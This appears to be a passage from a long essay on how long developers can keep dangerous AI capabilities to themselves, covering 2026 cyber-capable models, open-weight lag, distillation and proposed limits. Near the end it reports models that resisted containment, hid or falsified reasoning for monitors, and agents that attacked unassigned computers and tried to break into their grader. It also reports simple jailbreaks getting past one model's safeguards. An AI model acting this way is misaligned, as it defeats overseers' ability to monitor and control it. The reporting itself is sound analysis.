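A competitor reached similar ability almost at once. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated attacks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, both in April 2026. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, counted from the announcement of Mythos Preview, was therefore at most 23 days. OpenAI can hardly have copied the idea in that time, since developing and testing a large model takes months.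 The two companies had reached the same point separately, as Merton would have expected.

By June, OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, that beat Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 on important benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The security company Aisle claimed in the same article that its AI system already did better than Mythos in several tests. The article also said that researchers could find many of the same bugs without such models. Outsiders might therefore get some of a withheld model's results by using weaker models skilfully.

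### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released its model Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later, the company suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a government directive, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order* (2026). Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the US Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from the two models.

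The ban covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Anthropic's statement, quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). An American official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter. Anthropic cut off every customer, including Americans, to ensure it complied. Mythos Preview was not one of the two models in the order.

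Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not made the order public, so most of what is known about its terms comes from Anthropic. The government had not used export law against academic cryptographers in 1977, but this time it did act, targeting the use of a finished product.

The order could not undo the three days in which foreign rivals had been free to use Fable 5 and keep its answers, and OpenAI had comparable models. It also did not keep Anthropic's best work off the market for long. Figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) date the public release of a stronger successor, Fable 5.1, to 1 September.

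### When anyone could download a hacking model

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting flaws. During that time Z.ai tested its safeguards and gave access only to selected security partners. This was similar to Anthropic's approach, but much shorter.

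The journalists Baptista and Chen wrote that Z.ai presented the launch as a challenge to restricted models such as Mythos, and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers needed advanced tools too. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that lets people use and change them freely, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) dates the release to August. If Z.ai waited the full two weeks, the weights came out between 28 and 31 August, 143 to 146 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

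On 29 September Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but did not work on safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial reason to make its rival look bad in the comparison.

Outside tests support part of the claim. Ament and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model identified what each fix repaired and built a working attack, at about $1,000 per attack. This is easier than finding a new flaw, because the fix shows where to look. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on thirteen long simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best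 result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it still trailed the leading models.

GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Epoch AI rates it equal to the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. It was released in late August, so those models date from January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. The safest reading is that the public got a model with the same kind of ability in under five months, but may have waited longer for one as strong.

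Defenders therefore had less than five months' head start over attackers using open-weight models. Finding 10,000 flaws in that time was an achievement, but a flaw stays dangerous until users install the fix. The Firefox experiment shows that publishing a fix can help attackers in the days before users get it.

### The attacks on HAWK and AES

Anthropic also had to decide whether to publish findings made by Mythos Preview. On 28 July 2026 it announced that the model had found better ways to attack two cryptographic designs. Neither attack threatened any system in use.

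HAWK is a candidate standard for digital signatures that should resist quantum computers. It uses a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key describes the grid in a disguised form, and the private key is the transformation that removes the disguise. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would help an attacker, but they had not shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK. The model found one in about 60 hours. This reduced the expected work of recovering a key for HAWK's smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

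The second attack concerns AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions with fewer. The best attacks on seven rounds compare the cipher's output with a huge table prepared in advance, and one step had required trying 256 possible values. The model found a way of looking things up in the table that gives the same result whichever value is correct, so the attacker can skip that guess. The new lookup takes more computing, but after other improvements the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster. It is still purely theoretical because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, or about 4 × 10³¹. (CyberScoop's *Here's what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* puts this at "over 400 octillion", which is about a hundred times too low.)

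Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the American government and companies. It then published both methods in full, with working code for HAWK and a record of the model's reasoning when it found the key idea for AES. Only a small group therefore knew about the HAWK attack for four to eight weeks after HAWK's designers heard about it, plus however long Anthropic had already known.

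Some of this delay was spent checking results. The model took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then spent nearly a month verifying it. Anthropic announced other results without their methods while it was still checking them. One is an attack that recovers the key of a 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, on a desktop computer. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages, while the new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages. The full cipher has 24 rounds, so nobody is at risk, but other researchers now know that a far better attack exists. Google's announcement of its quantum circuits helped outsiders in the same way. The HAWK and AES attacks cost roughly $100,000 each in computing, which many companies and governments could afford once they had a similar model.

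### How far behind are open-weight models?

Several groups have measured how long it takes for models the public can download to match those companies already sell. Raschka, who writes about AI models, compares them using an index that combines scores on many tests. For each open-weight model, he counts the days from when a public closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The closed model Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

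The gap then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December it was 93 days. A figure taken on release day therefore understates the average gap. The same method puts R1 130 days behind, the number of days between o1-preview's release and its own.

The longer lag mentioned above for GLM-5.3, in cybersecurity, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Barry uses a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which estimates each test's difficulty and each model's ability from the scores, so that models can be compared even if they took different tests. A model's lag is the time since closed models first reached the same estimated ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this finding to 16 October 2026.

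AISI runs its own tests instead of combining published scores. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from four months earlier. On the long attack, it got only as far as a closed model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and a model may stall from losing track of a long plan rather than from lacking hacking skill. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

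| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
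| AISI, 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |

The measured lag depends as much on the choice of tests as on the subject. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months on those with public questions and by eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which raises a model's score more than its ability. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind than the shortest figures suggest.

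These measurements leave out models that developers have not released. A company might use a model internally for six months before selling it, and an open-weight model might match it three months later. The measured lag would be three months, but the company would have had the ability nine months before the public could download it. If the company never sells the model, it never appears on the chart. Raschka's line follows only publicly available models, so it leaves out Mythos Preview. He notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

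Open-weight developers also have unreleased models. Z.ai had GLM-5.3 for at least two weeks, and presumably longer, before it released the weights. A rival company or a government can therefore catch up well before the public can. OpenAI caught up with Mythos Preview in less than a month, while open-weight developers took nearly five months.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, records the replies and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer can do this without seeing the stronger model's weights or knowing how it was trained.

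DeepSeek's R1 paper reports a direct test in which training a small model on a stronger model's output worked far better than reinforcement learning alone. The researchers trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, much as they had trained R1-Zero, and it solved 47 per cent of the problems from the mathematics contest. They trained another copy on examples written by R1, and it solved 72.6 per cent. But DeepSeek had R1's full reasoning to copy. Companies that hide their models' reasoning give outsiders less to learn from, which is one practical benefit of OpenAI's decision to hide o1's.

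On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using it to build competing models. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

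Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. Reuters (2026), in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, quoted an American official who said Washington saw it as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official had a policy to defend, and people close to the developers may want to protect their reputation.

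The measured lags cannot show whether a company distilled a stronger model or worked independently. A company that distils has to wait until the stronger model is on sale, collect that model's answers and train its own, which would put it some months behind. A company working independently with fewer chips could easily be just as far behind. The R1 paper supports a mixed explanation, since it shows that distillation is powerful but also that DeepSeek could improve a large model a great deal without it. Z.ai likewise told Axios that it had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

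Withholding a model prevents outsiders from copying its answers, so it may preserve a developer's lead for longer than the time taken to catch up with public models suggests.

### Staff, papers, intruders and independent work

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. Dario Amodei, a co-author of the GPT-2 paper, left OpenAI in 2020 and helped found Anthropic. In 2025 Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models. Employees are not allowed to take files, but they remember which experiments failed. California, where many of these companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Training methods spread this way more easily than models, which are too large to memorize. GLM-5.3, for example, has 320 billion parameters, which would fill 320 gigabytes even at one byte each.

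DeepSeek published its paper on reasoning models without OpenAI's agreement, and OpenAI could not prevent it, just as Tartaglia could not stop Cardano from publishing. Since then, any company has been able to start from the published method without hiring anyone from OpenAI or copying its models.

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public, so outsiders learned of the theft more than a year after it happened. Thefts of model weights may also be missing from the public record because companies did not disclose them.

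Rivals can also reach the same result independently, without any of these routes. That is the best explanation for the shortest lead in this history, Anthropic's few weeks ahead of OpenAI. Both companies were training ever larger models to write and check code, and many of the skills a model needs to repair a flaw are also needed to exploit one. Rivals can now even use the same AI to do the research, as did two teams whose AI-written proofs arrived three hours apart.

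## What do these cases imply for withholding dangerous AI capabilities?

Judging by the recent cases, a company that withholds a dangerous AI capability can expect to have it to itself for months. That is long enough to repair many software flaws but too short to prepare for a new disease. A withheld model can also still do harm inside the company that built it. OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that developers agree on limits, but such an agreement would face some of the obstacles that defeated Szilard in 1939.

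### Ideas, weights and computing power

Like a mathematical result, a training idea is short enough for researchers to remember, and a capable rival can find it independently, as DeepSeek did with some of the ideas behind OpenAI's o1. The closest historical cases are public-key encryption and the two-stage hydrogen bomb, which outsiders rediscovered within about three to five years. AI ideas seem to stay secret for less time, because many companies are working on the same problems and hire one another's staff.

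A model's weights are more like a finished weapon than an idea. Klaus Fuchs could give Moscow a description of the plutonium bomb but not the plutonium, so the Soviet Union still needed four years to build its own bomb. Someone who copies a model's weights has the product itself and needs only enough chips to run it. But nobody can rediscover a particular set of weights by thinking, so a rival who doesn't steal them has to pay to train an equally good model. Guarding the computers therefore protects weights much better than it protects ideas.

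Computing power is AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. Western control of the known uranium ore delayed the Soviet bomb even after the design had leaked, and a company that knows how to train a leading model still cannot do it without enough chips. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he wants the United States to keep its export controls even while it discusses AI safety with China.

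Better training methods keep reducing the computing power that a given AI ability requires, whereas the critical mass of uranium is the same today as in 1945. If these methods cut the requirement by two-thirds each year, a model that costs $300 million to train now would cost about $11 million in three years. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, though he still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A shortage of chips could keep a rival behind the leader for a long time, but it would probably not stop the rival from reaching the leader's present ability within a few years.

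What a company withholds also determines whom it keeps out. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. A new scientific insight mainly helps skilled researchers. Code helps people who could not have written it, and model weights help people who cannot afford the training. Withholding the weights of a hacking model should therefore keep a small criminal gang from using one until a similar model is public, but it does much less to stop a wealthy state from training its own.

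### When a delay helps

Most arguments for withholding AI models are about delay. Nobody expects the secret to last, but defenders may be able to prepare before attackers catch up. Let L be the developer's exclusive period, s the time before defenders start work and R the time they need to finish. Attackers can then exploit unprepared defenders for

s + R − L

or not at all, if this is zero or less. Suppose a developer has a lead of six months.

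| Time defenders need | Developer publishes at once | Developer withholds, defenders start at once | Developer withholds, defenders learn only when attackers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month exposed | Never exposed | 1 month exposed, starting later |
| 2 years | 24 months exposed | 18 months exposed | 24 months exposed, starting later |

If a repair takes one month, defenders who start immediately finish five months before attackers arrive. If it takes two years, the lead is far too short to finish the repair, but it still helps. It may help more than the table suggests, because defenders secure some systems along the way. If they secure the same number each month, a quarter are safe when the attackers arrive, and total exposure (unprotected systems multiplied by months) falls by 44 per cent. The gain would be smaller if they left the most important systems until last.

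The right-hand column shows why keeping a secret from defenders only postpones the harm. Anthropic avoided this with Mythos Preview by giving software companies access as soon as it announced the model. But those companies had less than five months before a model with similar abilities was free to download, and a foreign intelligence agency could have caught up sooner.

The computer scientist Steven Bellovin concluded that he had been wrong to withhold an attack he discovered, because the main effect of the delay was to hinder countermeasures. Around 1990 he found a way to plant false records in DNS, the system in which Dan Kaminsky discovered another flaw in 2008. He showed his paper only to trusted colleagues and to CERT, a group that coordinates responses to security problems, but attackers eventually used the method anyway. He never learned whether somebody had leaked, stolen or rediscovered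 it (Bellovin 2011, *Lessons from Suppressing Research*).

### Why biology is different

The delay argument works well for software. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that programmers can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch can remove the flaw completely, and that many computers install it automatically. People have no equivalent protection against diseases, since some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against and HIV still has no vaccine.

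A six-month lead would not give defenders enough time, even if they worked at record speed. Scientists developed the first COVID-19 vaccines faster than any before them, but about eleven months passed between publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisations, and much of the world waited longer for doses. Those scientists also knew which virus they were fighting. An attacker needs only one pathogen, but defenders cannot prepare vaccines against everything a model might help someone make. Better ventilation, protective equipment and disease monitoring would work against many pathogens, but countries need years to put these in place.

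Knowing how to make a weapon may also do little to help people defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe's example is uranium enrichment, where a centrifuge blueprint does not help anyone build a better bunker.

A fixed delay therefore makes little sense for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The researchers who withheld a botulinum toxin's gene sequence in 2013 took a better approach and made its release conditional on an effective treatment. An AI developer could similarly wait for evidence that particular defences are in place before releasing a model. It could also sell access to the model but block requests for help with pathogens, as long as it kept the weights to itself.

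### The argument over publishing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this debate in his 2011 paper *Information Hazards*, which catalogues the ways true information can cause harm. He separates the danger of specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from the danger of a general idea and the danger of drawing attention to something already public. He says he does not try to weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so the paper offers reasons to think before publishing but no way to decide when to withhold something.

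Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that researchers arguing about GPT-2 in 2019 had borrowed their ideas from computer security. For example, Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, defended publishing his team's full language model by saying researchers needed such tools to guard against misuse. Security researchers can publish a flaw because somebody can patch it, but much AI misuse exploits ordinary social life. In 2019 criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make the world less secure in a significant fraction of cases.

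Their example does not fit Mythos Preview as well, because the model's main danger was to software, where they thought publication was safest. But publishing a model that finds flaws is different from publishing a single flaw, because a patch closes that flaw, while a model that anyone can download can keep finding others.

Advocates of open weights usually reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the extra harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with other tools. The graduates who copied GPT-2 wanted to show that a malicious group could easily do the same, which would make OpenAI's partial release pointless. Others, like Z.ai, stress that open models also help small defenders.

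Marginal risk is the right measure, but it depends on whose abilities are the baseline. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, because a release can still help many less capable ones. Comparing each release only with the one before can also mislead, since many small increases in risk may add up to a large one.

They also argue that researchers who would publish because they expect somebody else to do so soon should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is good advice for people who follow shared norms, since each of them could otherwise use the others as an excuse to publish. It is less useful to a company whose competitor will publish regardless. Craig Gidney's case for openness is stronger for quantum circuits, which nobody can run yet, than for an AI model that can hack, which works on the day someone downloads it.

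At the other extreme, some people want the most capable models to stay inside the leading companies. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) describes this plan as giving outsiders products built with the models but no direct access to them. Locking down the laboratories would protect the weights and prevent distillation, but would do less to keep ideas from spreading.

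### Warning people without helping attackers

Defenders cannot prepare for a capability they have never heard of, but warning them also reveals to everyone else that it exists. Al-Qaeda began exploring biological weapons after learning that the United States was worried about them. Silence can also reveal that a capability exists, as it did to Flerov in 1942.

The more surprising a warning is, the more it gives away. AI companies all expect larger models to become better at hacking, so announcing such a model tells them little about how to build one. News that a neglected training method works could save them months of work. A developer can often warn the public by describing what its model can do and how to defend against it, without revealing how it trained the model.

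OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted part of this disadvantage in November 2026, when he published measurements of how well the company's successive models predict text. He wrote that the measurements gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety standards outweighed this concern (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). He also gave the range of scores in which he expected the next transformative capabilities to appear.

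### Who can check a secret model?

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important evidence it had to leave out.

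Anthropic has a serious reason for its redactions, since helping every developer move faster could increase the danger. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and readers cannot tell which purpose a particular cut served. The US Atomic Energy Commission once used classification to hide embarrassing medical experiments. Secrecy can also hide honest mistakes, as it would have hidden the bugs in Google's quantum proof.

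One compromise is to let a few outsiders see everything. In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and the first had begun work by November. He compares them to supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. Evaluators could check such figures without publishing the methods behind them. However, any evaluator might leak something, and the public has to trust people whose evidence it cannot see.

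Secrecy can also concentrate power. If a company keeps the best models to itself, it can use them for research, hacking or business while competitors and governments guess what the models can do. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* lists preventing a concentration of power among the benefits of competition.

So far the United States has relied mainly on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

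### Harm from models that nobody has released

An unreleased AI model is more like the engineered flu viruses than del Ferro's equation, which could do no harm in his notebook. The model can act while its developer is still training or testing it, just as the viruses could have escaped from a laboratory whether or not a journal published the details.

Mills reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. She had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests, and that some had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. If so, even a company's staff may not know what a withheld model is doing.

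These sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check most of what they said. But unreleased models have already caused public incidents, including an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Amodei describes how a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computers they had not been asked to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet.

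An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's answer is more relevant to this danger, because slower releases don't prevent a model from escaping during a test. Releasing the model would not remove the danger either. Only better containment, safer training or not training the model would reduce it, and some of the employees favoured not training it.

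### Agreeing on limits

Szilard's plan needed the consent of every laboratory that could measure the neutrons from fission, so Joliot's refusal was enough to end it. The new proposals would limit what companies build, which makes them more like a moratorium than a pact of silence. They are less fragile in one respect, because a physicist who published gave the result to everyone, whereas a company that secretly exceeds a limit does not give its competitors the model. But the company does gain an advantage, and competitors who suspect this may stop complying too.

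On 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argued that rules must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and said that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

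They suggested measuring progress by perplexity, the score Pachocki had published. Perplexity is based on the probability a model gives each short piece of a text, and a lower score means better prediction. Pachocki wanted companies to stop at an agreed score until they reached a concrete safety milestone, such as finding a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Manheim (2026) objects that companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 840 for each. If one company splits the passage into 1,200 tokens and the other into 1,400, their scores per token are 0.70 and 0.60. The second model looks better only because the same total is divided among more tokens. Companies could fix this by dividing by the number of characters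 instead.

The problems Kaplan raises are harder to fix. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the finished model capable. He also thinks companies could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them to use more reinforcement learning. He still published Anthropic's scores and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures.

Fewer organizations can train a leading model today than could study uranium in 1939, which should make agreement easier. But how long they could slow down would also depend on the developers just behind them. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it for safety research. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail the leading models by roughly three to seven months. If only American companies slowed down, their Chinese competitors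 might catch up well within a year, though perhaps more slowly than the lag suggests if they rely on distilling the leading models. Amodei's plan includes talks with China, but American companies would not have to wait for them before acting. He opposes stopping altogether, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

American companies also face a legal obstacle that Szilard did not. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination would need government support. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Kaplan says each company could adopt Pachocki's limits on its own, which may be legally safer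 than a joint promise. But companies that announce matching limits one after another could still face the same accusation.

An exemption from the law could protect honest safety talks, but it could also help the largest companies keep out competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for one "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether AI companies should regulate themselves, and points out that Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. A general slowdown could help Anthropic stay ahead, even if Amodei's fears are sincere.

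Legislation would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies obeying a law don't need a private agreement. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. Such a law could cover every American developer, as Gregory Breit's committee covered American fission papers in 1940, but it would leave developers in China free to continue.
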